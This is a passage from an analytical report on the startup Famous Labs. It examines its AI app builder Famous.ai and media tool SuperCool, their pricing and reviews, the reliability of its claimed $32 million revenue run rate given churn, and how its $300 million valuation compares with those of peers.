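Mehr's time at Zoosk is better evidence that he could build a business of this size. Zoosk's 2013 revenue was more than five times the $32 million a year that Famous Labs claims, and it came from consumers who paid for an online service. The claimed figure would therefore not be out of line with what Mehr has done before. However, Zoosk took about six years to reach its 2013 revenue and was still losing money.

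## What the products do and what customers report

Famous.ai and SuperCool both seem to work, at least in short tests. Reviewers got functioning apps from Famous.ai within minutes, and one tester got usable marketing material from SuperCool after some rewriting. But no reviewer reported getting paying customers for an app, and several of the reviews come from sites with a financial interest in the subject. There are few reports from ordinary customers of either product. Famous.ai's paid plans start at $7 a month, or $35 for a year.

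### From a request to an app on Famous.ai

TechBullion's *Famous.ai Review* explains the service through the example of a personal trainer who wants an app that lets clients book sessions, pay and leave reviews, but doesn't include a build of it. HostAdvice's *Famous.ai Review 2026* gives the fullest account of a real build, a habit-tracking app made by the reviewer. The trainer would go through much the same steps.

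The trainer types the request in plain English, chooses a website, mobile app or crypto project, and can upload images to guide the design. Famous.ai expands the request into a list of features. For the habit tracker, the list included a database, push notifications, charts, data export, and login by email, Google or Apple. Users can edit the list before the build starts. It is worth reading closely, because a one-sentence request for a booking app leaves out many details, such as how late a client can cancel and what happens when two clients want the same hour.

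Famous.ai then writes the code and shows its progress in a live log. The HostAdvice reviewer had a working preview in under ten minutes. The code uses React and TypeScript, standard tools for building web interfaces, so a hired programmer could take it over. Users can also download all the code and run the app elsewhere.

The app stores bookings and client accounts in Supabase, an outside service that hosts databases and handles logins. The user connects a Supabase account, and Famous.ai sets up the database and login screens.

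The trainer must still check who can see which records. HostAdvice's *Famous.ai vs Lovable (2026)* describes a flaw, disclosed in mid-2025, that exposed more than 170 apps built with Lovable, a rival app builder. Their Supabase databases lacked rules about which users could read which records, so strangers could read and change the data. HostAdvice did not report the same flaw in apps from Famous.ai, but it advised users of both services to check these rules by hand before launch. Customers who chose Famous.ai because they can't program may find this difficult.

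To take payments, the trainer needs an account with Stripe, a payment processor, and must paste three of its keys into Famous.ai. One lets the app's server charge customers, another runs the checkout page, and the third lets the app verify that messages about renewals and cancellations come from Stripe. The HostAdvice reviewer requested subscriptions in one sentence and finished the setup in minutes, but did not mention making a test payment. A booking app could take a client's money and fail to record the session, and the trainer would find that fault only by trying a purchase.

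Publishing to the web takes one click. The habit tracker went live within seconds at an address on deploypad.app, and paying users can attach their own domain. According to TechBullion, users can also submit an app to Apple's and Google's stores from the Famous.ai website without owning a Mac. They still need their own store accounts and must meet the stores' requirements, according to AI Agent Store's *Famous.ai*, a directory entry that draws on Famous.ai's own site as of 12 November 2026. None of the reviewers reported getting an app into either store.

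Users make later changes through chat requests as simple as "change primary color to blue". If something breaks, they can paste in the error message and ask for a fix, or return to an earlier saved version. HostAdvice found the visual editor immature and had to edit the code for some small adjustments. B12's *Famous AI* warns that complex edits can have unexpected results, as they can with most tools of this kind, so a trainer who adds group classes should check that individual bookings still work.

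Famous.ai does not disclose which AI models write its code. Lovable, by contrast, names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as suppliers, according to HostAdvice. Not knowing the models makes it harder for Famous.ai's customers to understand a sudden change in quality, and for outsiders to estimate what each build costs the company.

### From a request to a finished file on SuperCool

SuperCool mainly makes documents and media. *What Building Launch Assets with SuperCool Actually Looks Like*, a post on the small-business forum Indie Hackers, follows one project from start to finish. The tester wanted to launch a paid community for freelance designers and wrote a single request that specified the audience, the tone and the kinds of material needed.

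SuperCool divided the job into smaller tasks and worked through them without asking questions. It delivered text for a landing page, a welcome guide, five social media posts and simple branding, all in a PDF. The tester rewrote parts of the text to sound more personal and would have adjusted the visuals before publishing them. Famous Labs claimed at the launch that SuperCool learns each user's voice over time, but one project is too little to test that.

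The sequence is similar for a slide deck. AI News' *SuperCool review* (2026) describes SuperCool as a replacement for a chain of separate tools. According to a fuller copy of the review on another site, the system outlines the presentation, makes images and charts, then assembles ten or more slides into a file that opens in PowerPoint. Users can't change anything while it works. They have to wait for the result, comment on it in the chat and let SuperCool make a new version. This is a small nuisance with slides, but it could waste a lot of time on a long video with a mistake in the first scene.

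Famous Labs says users can specify the mood, style and pacing of the music they request. Supercool's May release on video ads described a business going from logo to mascot to finished ad in one session. Neither the Indie Hackers post nor *SuperCool review* describes a video or piece of music that the product made, so the company's own claims are the only evidence of their quality. This gap is significant because the company promotes video so often.

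There is also no independent test of Humanoid, the SuperCool feature that works inside a customer's social media accounts. SuperCool contrasts it with tools that leave the posting to someone else. A person who does the posting can catch mistakes first. This matters because a rude reply to a customer or money spent on the wrong ad is harder to undo than a bad slide that no one else has seen yet.

Famous Labs calls the system behind SuperCool "proprietary", but in an undated release Supercool described AI models as increasingly interchangeable and said it was competing on workflow design. A company with an unusually strong model of its own would be unlikely to say that. SuperCool probably combines outside models with its own software for planning and assembly, though Famous Labs has not confirmed this. Many AI products work this way, but it would make SuperCool easier to copy.

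The sales pitch also differs between releases. The undated release promotes SuperCool as aiming for one finished result, unlike tools that produce many variations, but in November 2026 Supercool was selling it as a way to produce many variations of an ad.

### Plans, credits and refunds

Famous.ai sells subscriptions that include a monthly allowance of "build credit", which customers use each time the AI generates or edits something. The yearly prices and credits below come from HostAdvice's comparison of Famous.ai with Lovable. The monthly prices of Lift-Off and Cruise come from Tyler's *Famous.ai Review* (2025) on the software review site Techraisal and may have changed since.

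| Plan | Price per month, paid monthly | Price per month, paid yearly | Build credit per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | $2, at most $1 a day |
| Mini | $7 | $2.94 | $7 |
| Spark | $47 | $20 | $52 |
| Lift-Off | $97 | $41 | $120 |
| Cruise | $194 | $81 | $240 |
| Cosmos | not listed | $3,313 | $10,000 |

AI Agent Store found the same Mini prices on Famous.ai's site in November 2026. The free plan allows only public projects. A user who spends the full dollar a day uses up the plan in two days. There are several larger plans between Cruise and Cosmos.

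A customer who pays yearly for Spark gets $52 of build credit for $20, and one on Cosmos gets about three dollars of credit for every dollar paid. If each dollar of credit cost Famous Labs a dollar in fees to model suppliers, it would lose heavily on every yearly subscriber who used the full allowance. Either the credits cost much less to supply than their face value, or the company counts on many customers leaving them unused. Public information doesn't show which, though the answer strongly affects whether the revenue is profitable.

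Famous.ai charges extra to host each live app, at a rate that depends partly on traffic, and larger plans come with discounts of up to 37%. Customers can put an idle app into "Sleep Mode" to reduce the charge. HostAdvice called the fees modest for most small projects but gave no amounts, so the total cost of the trainer's booking app is unclear. Stripe and Supabase may also charge separately.

Famous.ai doesn't refund payments except where the law requires it, according to HostAdvice's earlier review. This makes the low-priced yearly plans risky for customers who may quit early. A customer who pays $240 for a year of Spark and quits after two months would have spent $94 by paying monthly.

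Famous.ai has also used a much more aggressive sales page, if a copy on the design portfolio site Coroflot is genuine. *AIs DEAD. USE SYNTHETIC INTELLIGENCE INSTEAD* offers a subscription for $27 a month and gives the "regular" price as $97. The subscription renews automatically, and customers can cancel at any time. The page does not specify the plan or how much a customer can build. The copy is marked copyright 2025, and someone has added a note at the top saying it comes from "a real website", so it is weak evidence of what customers saw. None of the price lists includes a lifetime plan.

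SuperCool's prices are harder to establish. Famous Labs gave none in the launch release or the December release on images, video and music. *SuperCool review* and the Indie Hackers post don't mention a price either, though both are meant to help readers decide whether to use the product. SuperCool's refund terms are also unclear.

The public version of Famous.ai is a product for individuals and very small firms, although Famous Labs has expressed interest in large customers. HostAdvice found no shared accounts or team plan. Five people on yearly Spark plans would pay $100 a month in total, while Lovable charges $25 for any number of users. HostAdvice also found no public confirmation that Famous.ai had passed the outside security audits that large companies often require. TechBullion mentions custom pricing and dedicated support for enterprises, so Famous Labs may negotiate such deals privately.

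HostAdvice names Deal.ai Inc. as the operator of Famous.ai, and the sales page copy links to Deal.ai's terms of service and privacy policy. Famous.ai customers therefore seem to contract with the company behind the older product. If so, sales of both products may well appear in the same accounts, which makes it more likely that the $32 million run rate includes both. Anyone searching for a Form D could also look under Deal.ai Inc.

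### The hands-on tests

Three reviewers describe building something with Famous.ai. The most demanding project was HostAdvice's habit tracker, which had a dashboard, progress charts, achievement badges and a data export tool. The reviewer encountered no serious errors in the first build. HostAdvice's comparison of Famous.ai with Lovable describes the same build, so the two articles cover only one test.

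That test is also older than its title suggests. The HostAdvice review lists plans that capped the number of messages, such as 100 a month for $47, while Tyler's review, updated on 24 November 2025, already lists the plans with build credit. The HostAdvice reviewer therefore probably built the app before late November 2025, so the strengths and faults in the review may be out of date.

Tyler asked for a mobile app to track employees' holidays, sick days and parental leave, and specified two brand colors. The first version worked on a phone. Tyler could pick dates and request a holiday, then switch to a manager's view that showed requests awaiting approval. This is a better test than a screenshot because it involved two kinds of user. However, Tyler did not report whether the app kept the data or stopped one employee from seeing another's sick leave, which an employer would need to know first.

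*Famous.ai Review* (2026), an unsigned article published on SentiSight.ai in February, describes an internal business tool with working navigation. It doesn't give the request or say what the tool was for. The reviewer warns that vague requests lead to disappointing results and that programmers may find the service too restrictive.

All three reviews are favorable, but none describes an app after real customers had used it for a month, when problems with security, payments and later edits would be most likely to appear.

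### Who paid for the reviews

HostAdvice receives money from companies it reviews, though it says this does not affect its ratings. It judged Lovable better than Famous.ai in five of six categories, so its coverage of Famous.ai was not simply flattering. Its earlier review gives Famous.ai a very positive verdict, but directly below that scores it 0.0 for ease of use, support, features, reliability and pricing. Presumably nobody filled in the scores, which is a reason to rely on the reviewer's descriptions instead.

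B12 recommends Famous.ai for people with no technical background, although it sells its own AI website builder and advertises it on the same page. AI Agent Store sells its own AI agents and does not report testing Famous.ai. TechBullion estimates that Famous.ai suits 80% of the apps that start-ups, creators and small businesses want, but its article reads like an advertisement and does not report any testing either.

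The fuller copy of *SuperCool review* is labeled "Sponsored Content", meaning someone paid for its publication, so its praise deserves very little weight. It is still useful for the order of the steps and for its concession that users have little control during a run.

Tyler, the SentiSight.ai article and the Indie Hackers post carry no visible disclosure of payment. The last two are oddly alike, although they cover different products on different sites. One introduces its approach with "Instead of testing features in isolation" and the other with "Instead of evaluating features in isolation". They also share section headings, with only the product's name changed. The same person may have written both, or two people may have worked from the same instructions or used the same AI writing tool. This doesn't prove that Famous Labs paid for them, but it would be a mistake to count them as two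 independent opinions.

### Ratings, complaints and usage

Customer opinions are much harder to find than reviews. Neither product has an easy-to-find page on Trustpilot, a customer review site, though customers may have posted elsewhere or under the Deal.ai name. AI Agent Store's listing lets visitors rate Famous.ai but shows no user score. Tyler's review and the Indie Hackers post have no comments. B12 mentions early users who launched apps within hours, but doesn't name any or link to their apps.

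The clearest sign of outside interest comes from a customer of Base44, a competing app builder. In *App Store Integration like Famous.ai*, a post on Base44's feedback board, JRK007 asked the company to copy Famous.ai's built-in publishing to app stores. The request suggests that the feature is attractive and fairly unusual, but it doesn't show that JRK007 had used it successfully or paid for it.

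A small number of complaints is weak evidence that customers are satisfied. Happy customers rarely write about a cheap subscription, and those who forget to cancel may not notice for months. A few angry reviews would be weak evidence too, since people who feel cheated have more reason to post. Even a large set of ratings would cover only the customers who chose to write, and companies can raise the share of positive reviews by asking satisfied customers to post them.

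Usage estimates would help more, but AI Agent Store gives only a "popularity level" of 36%, which it doesn't explain. App download counts would help little because customers use Famous.ai in a web browser, and the apps they publish belong to them. Web traffic would be a better measure, although visitors who try the free plan and leave bring in no revenue.

The tests make it quite unlikely that Famous.ai has no real product, and they make paid subscriptions plausible. They give almost no indication of how many subscribers there are, because the product would look the same to a reviewer if it had only 500. At the listed prices, Famous.ai alone could bring in $32 million a year from about 57,000 customers on the monthly Spark plan or from more than 900,000 on the yearly Mini plan.

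## What a $32 million run rate can and cannot show

A run rate of $32 million a year is about $2.67 million a month. If that was ordinary monthly revenue, Famous Labs was already a substantial business in January 2026. It may still have collected much less than $32 million over the following year, because customers of cheap AI products tend to leave quickly. And if the company extrapolated the run rate from prepaid annual plans, one-off purchases or an unusually good week, its regular revenue could have been a small fraction of that.

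### How many customers it would take

Suppose Famous.ai brought in the whole $2.67 million and every customer had the same plan. At its listed prices, it would need roughly this many customers:

| Plan | If all pay monthly | If all pay yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Mini | 381,000 | 907,000 |
| Spark | 56,700 | 133,000 |
| Lift-Off | 27,500 | 65,000 |
| Cruise | 13,700 | 32,900 |
| Cosmos | no monthly price listed | 805 |

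Tens of thousands of customers would be plausible for a successful AI app builder. Base44, a rival owned by the website company Wix, reached $150 million in ARR in mid-May 2026, up from $100 million in early March, according to MarketBeat (2026).

Customers are presumably on a mix of plans, and a few large ones would change the count a lot. A hundred customers on Cosmos would bring in about as much as 7,000 on monthly Spark. SuperCool also contributes some revenue, and Deal.ai probably does too. *Famous Labs*, an entry in Preqin's investment database, gives the company's legal name as Deal.ai Inc. and describes subscriptions as only part of its revenue, but cites no source for either.

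### How the method changes the result

Suppose a company sells 1,000 annual plans at $1,200 each in one month. It collects $1.2 million, and multiplying that by 12 gives an annual run rate of $14.4 million. But these customers won't pay again for a year, so the recurring revenue is only $1.2 million a year. Standard accounting avoids this mistake by spreading each payment over the period of service, which here gives $100,000 a month.

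Other kinds of sales cause similar problems. speedrun's *Make ARR Useful Again*, from the start-up program of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, lists the most common errors as annualizing a spiky month, treating a surge in usage as permanent and counting one-time fees as recurring. The examples below are invented:

| Sales in one month | Cash collected | Cash × 12 | Recurring revenue per year |
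|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 annual plans at $1,200 | $1.2 million | $14.4 million | $1.2 million |
| 10,000 one-off credit packs at $50 | $0.5 million | $6 million | $0 |
| 2,000 lifetime plans at $500 | $1 million | $12 million | $0 |
| 20,000 monthly plans at $50, with 10% of buyers getting refunds | $1 million | $12 million | $10.8 million |
| 30,000 monthly plans at $50 in a launch month, with 40% of buyers staying on | $1.5 million | $18 million | $7.2 million |

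Zero is a little low for the credit packs, since some customers will buy again. speedrun suggests reporting such sales separately and counting them as recurring only once they have been stable for, say, six months. Lifetime plans are worse than the table suggests, because the customer never pays again but keeps using a service that costs money to run. Refunds usually matter less. Villpress gives median refund rates of 4.2% for AI apps and 3.5% for other subscription apps.

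The annual-plan error could be very large for Famous Labs, because Famous.ai charges less than half as much per month to customers who pay for a year. About 11,100 people buying yearly Spark plans at $240 would produce $2.67 million of cash in one month. Multiplying that by 12 gives a run rate of $32 million, which is 12 times the recurring revenue of $2.67 million a year. This is close to a worst case, and there is no sign that Famous Labs calculated its run rate this way.

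A run rate also depends on the length of the period used to calculate it. At the end of August 2026, Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, had ARR of about $1.6 billion based on its August revenue multiplied by 12, but more than $2 billion based on the last week's revenue multiplied by 52, according to Huxiu's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* (2026). If Famous Labs used the weekly method, it could have reached a $32 million run rate with a single week of about $615,000 in revenue.

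A seasonal peak can have the same effect. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI's finance chief, the company's advertising business had an annualized run rate of $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday spike. Famous Labs announced its figure on 21 January, so the period it used could well have included holiday sales or SuperCool's launch.

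Even a company under intense scrutiny can have several defensible revenue figures. In August 2026, news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $68 billion, a figure that included its partners' gross revenue. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that the company told prospective investors in October that it was approaching $50 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized. The company projected about $35 billion for the whole of 2026. The largest figure is nearly twice the smallest, even though no sales were invented.

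### What churn does to the next twelve months

A run rate equals next year's revenue only if new sales exactly replace lost revenue. If the company wins no new customers and loses a fixed share *c* of its revenue each month, and the first month brings in *R*, its twelve-month revenue is *R* × (1 − (1 − *c*)¹²) / *c*.

With *R* at $2.67 million and 10% monthly churn, the total is about $19.1 million, and 28% of the original revenue remains after a year. With 5% churn, the total is about $24.5 million and 54% remains. These are illustrations, not estimates for Famous Labs, which has published no churn figure and has surely won some new customers since January.

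If the revenue came from 56,700 customers on monthly Spark plans, 10% monthly churn would mean the company had to replace about 5,700 customers every month to keep its run rate at $32 million. Over a year, it would need about 68,000 new customers, more than it started with.

### How long customers keep AI subscriptions

Two large data sets suggest that 10% monthly churn is not a pessimistic assumption for cheap AI products.

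The larger one comes from RevenueCat, which handles subscriptions for mobile apps. It covers 3,519 AI apps (counting iPhone and Android versions separately) and more than 50 million paid subscriptions that began between July 2024 and June 2025. After a year, 6.1% of monthly subscriptions to AI apps were still active, against 9.5% for other apps. Among annual plans, 21.1% of those for AI apps renewed, against 30.7% for other apps.

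Much of the retention gap between the best and worst AI apps arose at the first renewal. In the 30% of AI apps with the best retention, 57.9% of monthly subscribers renewed the first time, compared with 30.2% in the worst 30%. The worst group also contained more apps launched since 2024 and skewed toward photo, video and entertainment apps. SuperCool is new and makes a lot of video, so this is a mildly bad sign for it.

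AI apps can be good businesses despite high churn. RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026), which covers more than 115,000 apps, found that AI apps earned 41% more per paying customer than other apps, even though their customers left 30% faster. In the retention study, the typical paying customer of an AI app was worth $30.16 in the first year. That is less than the price of one month of Spark, so the typical app in the data is probably much cheaper than most of Famous.ai's plans.

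The second data set is a closer match. For *The AI churn wave*, Poyar worked with the subscription analytics company ChartMogul to compare about 3,500 software companies, some 200 of them built around AI, using 2025 data from companies with at least $250,000 of ARR. The median AI company's gross revenue retention over a year was 40%, meaning it kept 40% of its recurring revenue after cancellations and downgrades, not counting upgrades.

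Retention rose with price. Poyar found that AI products costing less than $50 a month kept 23%, those at $50 to $249 kept 45%, and those above $250 kept 70%. Famous.ai's Mini and Spark plans fall in the first group, and Lift-Off and Cruise fall in the second when customers pay monthly.

Applying these rates to $2.67 million a month, again with no new customers, gives the following:

| Retention rate | Left after a year | Equivalent monthly loss | Revenue over twelve months |
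|---|---|---|---|
| AI apps on monthly plans (RevenueCat) | 6.1% | 20.8% | $12.0 million |
| AI products under $50 a month (Poyar) | 23% | 11.5% | $17.8 million |
| AI products at $50 to $249 (Poyar) | 45% | 6.4% | $22.8 million |
| AI products above $250 (Poyar) | 70% | 2.9% | $27.3 million |
| Nobody leaves | 100% | 0% | $32.0 million |

The first row is probably too pessimistic for Famous Labs. RevenueCat followed new subscribers, who leave fastest, whereas an existing customer base also includes people who have stayed for months. It also counted anyone who switched plans as lost. The apps it tracked are mobile, while people use Famous.ai in a web browser, often for work.

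Poyar's figures have weaknesses too. Each size group has about 50 AI companies, so Poyar described those comparisons as only directional. According to a reply to a reader on Growth Unhinged, the retention rates are three-month averages scaled up to a year, which makes them a kind of run rate as well. Median retention at AI companies was also improving quickly, from 27% in January 2025 to 40% in September. Retention was about twice as high at the more established AI companies as at the early-stage ones, which would favor Famous Labs if its revenue figure is right.

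Neither study isolates AI app builders, and Wix has reported "improving retention" at Base44 without giving a number. A customer who wants one app can build it, download the code and cancel, but a customer whose live app runs on Famous.ai's hosting has a good reason to keep paying. Retention therefore probably depends heavily on how many customers launch an app, and there is no public data on that.

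Ordinary business software loses customers much more slowly. According to The SaaS CFO's *Your 88% GRR Benchmark Is Gone. The New Median Is 84%*, median gross revenue retention fell from 88% to 84% in 2025. Ambassador describes the sample as 342 business software and AI companies. If Famous Labs has many large customers on yearly contracts, this would be the better benchmark.

*Retention Is All You Need* (Rodriguez and Immerman, 2025) offers a more favorable way to read the AI data. It argues that "AI tourists" sign up out of curiosity and mostly leave within three months, and that the remaining customers are fairly loyal. It proposes measuring retention from the third month instead of the first. Its evidence comes from dozens of top-performing AI companies, so it is weak evidence about the average one. Rodriguez and Immerman also both work at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in such companies.

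Even on this view, the January figure could include payments from customers who were only trying SuperCool out, because the product was so new that none of its customers had yet reached the end of their third month.

### Why revenue is not profit

An AI app builder pays for the computing its customers use, hosting and payment processing. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs like these, and it has to cover advertising, salaries and all other expenses.

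Base44 is the best available comparison for margins. Ynetnews' *Wix beats expectations as AI platform Base44 drives 15% revenue growth* reported that Base44's margin was nearly zero at the beginning of 2026 and that Wix expected around 60% in the second half. On $32 million of revenue, a 60% margin would leave $19.2 million to run the company, while a margin near zero would leave almost nothing.

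Wix attributed the improvement to lower AI running costs from Base 1, a language model it developed for Base44. Famous Labs has not announced a comparable saving. If it buys most of its AI from outside suppliers, its margin could be closer to Base44's earlier one, although those suppliers' prices may have fallen too. Wix as a whole, which mostly sells ordinary website subscriptions, had a gross margin of 68% in the last quarter of 2025, according to MarketBeat. All of these Wix figures leave out some costs that standard accounting rules include.

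Wix's finance chief also called AI costs "front-loaded", because users consume the most when they first build. This makes high churn more expensive than it looks, since customers who build intensively for a month and then cancel are the least profitable, and a fast-growing company has many new customers. Credit limits help by capping each customer's use. Sacra notes that a heavy Base44 user might consume ten times as many credits as a casual one, and has to buy more when the monthly pool runs out.

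Advertising is an additional cost. Calcalist reported that Wix's quarterly sales and marketing expenses rose 67% in a year to $173 million, and linked the rise to heavy marketing of Base44. Suppose again that Famous Labs has 56,700 Spark customers, with 10% monthly churn and a 60% gross margin. It would have $1.6 million a month left after direct costs. If each new customer costs $200 in advertising (an invented figure), replacing those who leave would cost $1.1 million a month. At $300 per customer, the company would lose money even before paying salaries.

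Growth doesn't necessarily fix this. OpenAI's losses widened in the same quarter in which its revenue reached $10 billion, as Dina reported.

### The dispute over ARR and run rate

In April 2026 an argument broke out over how AI start-ups describe their revenue. Scott Stevenson of Spellbook, a legal AI company, said he knew of start-ups that were misrepresenting theirs. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, then published guidance for founders. Artificial Lawyer reprinted it in *Y Combinator Tells Founders ‘Be Truthful’ On Revenue* (2026).

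Tan ranks several measures by how impressive they are, from non-binding letters of intent up to recurring revenue. Tan says a company may call one month's sales times 12 its "annual revenue run rate", but should never shorten this to ARR. Famous Labs' wording in January met this standard. Tan also says a marketplace should count only its own cut of the sales it handles, which would apply to any future figure that includes FamousPay.

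Y Combinator is a slightly odd source for this advice. One investor told Garfinkle in 2025 that founders in its program had come to think it was reasonable to annualize "whatever they've got in week nine."

Some critics think better labels won't be enough. ARR became popular because business software customers usually renewed, found it hard to switch and cost little to serve. Huxiu argues that AI companies selling access to their models struggle to meet any of these conditions. Famous.ai has much the same difficulty, at least with customers who pay monthly and can take their code elsewhere. Poyar describes contracts that let customers leave after three months, which 70–80% of them do.

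Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* reports that OpenAI's revenue chief, in an internal memo, accused Anthropic of inflating its run rate through the way it counts sales made via Amazon and Google. Yet OpenAI's own $68 billion figure included partners' gross revenue, reportedly to make it comparable with Anthropic's.

The main reply to the critics is that past revenue badly understates the size of a fast-growing company. Suppose a company's monthly revenue has grown by 15% a month to $2.67 million. It took in about $16.6 million over the past twelve months, but would take in $32 million over the next twelve without growing at all. MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, is an example. It averaged $19.4 million a month in the first half of 2026, while the ARR of more than $800 million it gave in August implies over $66 million a month. The first-half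 average almost certainly understates MiniMax's size by August, though the ARR may overstate it because it was calculated by multiplying one week's revenue by 52.

Very fast growth has also become more common. The newsletter lobstercap cites a finding by the payments company Stripe that twice as many new start-ups reached $10 million of ARR within three months in 2025 as in 2024. So SuperCool's newness alone is not a good reason to dismiss the $32 million.

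The reply is convincing about a company's present size, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the revenue will last, because revenue gained in three months can be lost just as quickly. It also works best when a company has published several run rates over time. Famous Labs has published only one, which could reflect either steady growth or one good month.

### What would make the figure interpretable

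A handful of disclosures would resolve most of the uncertainty, and none would require Famous Labs to publish full accounts:

- The period and formula behind the $32 million, and whether yearly payments were spread over twelve months. This would rule out the worst case, in which recurring revenue was under $3 million.
- Revenue for each month from mid-2025 onward, after refunds, with subscriptions separate from credits and other one-off sales.
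- The number of paying customers on each product, split between monthly and yearly plans.
- The share of customers still paying after three months and after twelve, grouped by when they joined.
- Gross margin and advertising spending for the same months.

If the company published only one of these, monthly revenue would probably be the most useful, because it would make a launch spike or a holiday sale obvious. Famous Labs could more simply publish its total revenue for 2026, which it will soon know and which anyone could compare directly with the $32 million.

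## How the valuation compares with those of other start-ups

Famous Labs' $300 million valuation is about 30 times the typical figure for a pre-seed round in 2025, but it is much less unusual for an AI company with $32 million in yearly revenue. The valuation is about 9.4 times revenue, while Replit, Lovable and Cognition, three well-known companies that sell AI tools for making software, raised money in 2026 at roughly 17 to 56 times revenue. However, the most similar company, the app builder Emergent, raised money in the same week at about the same valuation with more than $50 million in revenue, or about 6 times revenue.

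### From a small purchase to the price of a company

Startup Intros gives a figure of $20 million without citing a source. At a $300 million valuation, that amount would buy between 6% and 7% of Famous Labs, and $1 million would buy about 0.33%.

Suppose the company has 100 million shares after the round, and an investor pays $1 million for 333,333 of them. That is $3 a share, which values all 100 million at $300 million. But nobody offered $3 each for the other 99.7 million shares, and the investor only had to think that a third of one percent of the company was worth $1 million.

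Public share prices also come from trades in a small part of a company, but any shareholder who thinks the price is too high can sell, which pushes it down. In a private round, investors who think the price is too high don't invest, and the deal goes ahead if the company finds one or two who disagree. A small private round therefore shows what the most optimistic investors would pay. A large one is better evidence of what the company is worth, because it needs either many willing investors or a few who are confident enough to risk a lot.

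### Why a valuation cap is not an agreed value

If the $300 million is a valuation cap, the investors haven't agreed that the company is worth that much today. An investor who puts in *I* under a post-money SAFE with a cap of *C* gets a share that depends on *V*, the company's valuation in the next round. The share is *I*/*V* if *V* is below the cap and *I*/*C* if it is above. The stake is therefore worth *I* or *I* × *V*/*C*, whichever is larger.

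Here is what would happen to $20 million, ignoring dilution from the next round's investors:

| Valuation at the next round | Ordinary shares bought at $300 million | SAFE with a $300 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 6.67%, worth $6.7 million | 20%, worth $20 million |
| $150 million | 6.67%, worth $10 million | 13.3%, worth $20 million |
| $300 million | 6.67%, worth $20 million | 6.67%, worth $20 million |
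| $600 million | 6.67%, worth $40 million | 6.67%, worth $40 million |

If the company is later valued at $100 million, an ordinary shareholder who bought in at $300 million has lost two-thirds of the investment on paper, while the SAFE investor has lost nothing. So an investor could accept a $300 million cap while thinking the company is worth much less. The main danger for the SAFE investor is that the company fails before it raises another round.

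Carta's *In the pre-seed market, valuation caps on new SAFEs keep getting bigger* (2026) describes the typical cap as a little higher than what investors and managers think the company is currently worth, and lower than the valuation both expect in the next priced round. If Famous Labs followed that custom, $300 million would be a somewhat optimistic estimate of its value in January. But the custom comes from a market in which most deals are far smaller, and no one is required to follow it.

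Carta's pre-seed figures leave out rounds that set a share price, so the popularity of SAFEs at that stage doesn't show which instrument Famous Labs used. In a broader count of early-stage deals by Carta (2026), 77% used SAFEs and 15% used priced shares. Most rounds of $3 million to $4 million used SAFEs, while priced shares were more common in larger rounds. Famous Labs therefore probably used SAFEs if it raised a few million dollars, but a priced round is considerably more likely if it raised $20 million.

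### How share terms inflate a headline valuation

Even a real share price can exaggerate what a company is worth. The main study of this, *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017), examined 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion.

A post-money valuation multiplies the newest share price by the total number of shares, even though the shares usually aren't equally valuable. New investors typically get preferred shares with a liquidation preference, which is the right to be paid back first in a sale. Part of the price they pay is for this protection, so applying the same price to the founders' unprotected shares overstates their value.

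To measure the effect, Gornall and Strebulaev read the companies' certificates of incorporation, the legal filings that set out what each class of share receives. They then worked backward from the price. In the simplest case, an investor who put in *I* at a post-money valuation of *P* chooses between two payouts when another company buys the start-up for *X*:

- convert to common shares and take (*I*/*P*) × *X*
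- keep the preferred shares and take *I*, or all of *X* if there is less than *I* to take

The investor picks the larger payout. If the company goes public instead, preferred shares usually have to convert and the protection disappears. The model averages the payouts over the possible sale prices and dates, discounts them to the present, and finds the fair value, which is the company value today at which the average equals *I*. The main assumptions are that the company's value has a volatility of 90% a year and that investors wait four years on average for a sale or stock market listing.

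In the standard example, a company raises $100 million at a post-money valuation of $1 billion on ordinary terms. Its fair value comes out at $771 million, so the headline is 30% too high. Changing one thing at a time gives:

| Change to the standard example | Headline above fair value |
|---|---|
| No change | 30% |
| New investor ranks ahead of earlier investors | 36% |
| New investor is sure of its money back in a stock market listing | 56% |
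| New investor gets at least twice its money back in a sale, if there is enough | 94% |
| New investor puts in $400 million | 14% |
| New investor puts in $10 million | 44% |

A valuation can overstate a company's worth by more when investors put in less money, which is especially relevant to Famous Labs. If an investor puts $900 million into a company valued at $1 billion, the valuation can't be much too high, because the company has at least that $900 million. But an investor who puts in $10 million at that valuation will probably get it back even after a very bad sale, because that small claim is paid before nearly everyone else's.

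A start-up's reported valuation can be far higher than its fair value. In October 2014, the payments company Square sold $150 million of well-protected shares at $15.46 each, which implied a valuation of $6 billion. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated its fair value at $2.2 billion. Thirteen months later, Square went public at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before counting the money it raised. In 2008, SpaceX reported a valuation 36% higher than in its previous round by promising new investors twice their money back. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that its fair value had fallen by 67%.

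In the final version of the study, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) found that the headline valuations of 135 unicorns averaged 48% above fair value, and that 14 were more than double it. Common shares, the kind founders and employees hold, were 56% overvalued. At fair value, almost half the companies would lose their unicorn status.

The results depend on the model, but not very strongly on its most debatable assumption, the volatility. Varying it from 50% to 130% keeps the overvaluation in the standard example between 26% and 31%. A more serious limit is the model's assumption that the new investors paid a fair price for their own shares. It corrects for generous terms but not for excessive enthusiasm, so a company in a fashionable field could be overvalued by more.

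There seems to be little newer research on the question. Naked Capitalism's *After We Amplified Warnings of Wildly Overvalued Unicorns, They Crash and Burn* (2025) is a blog's commentary on the earlier study.

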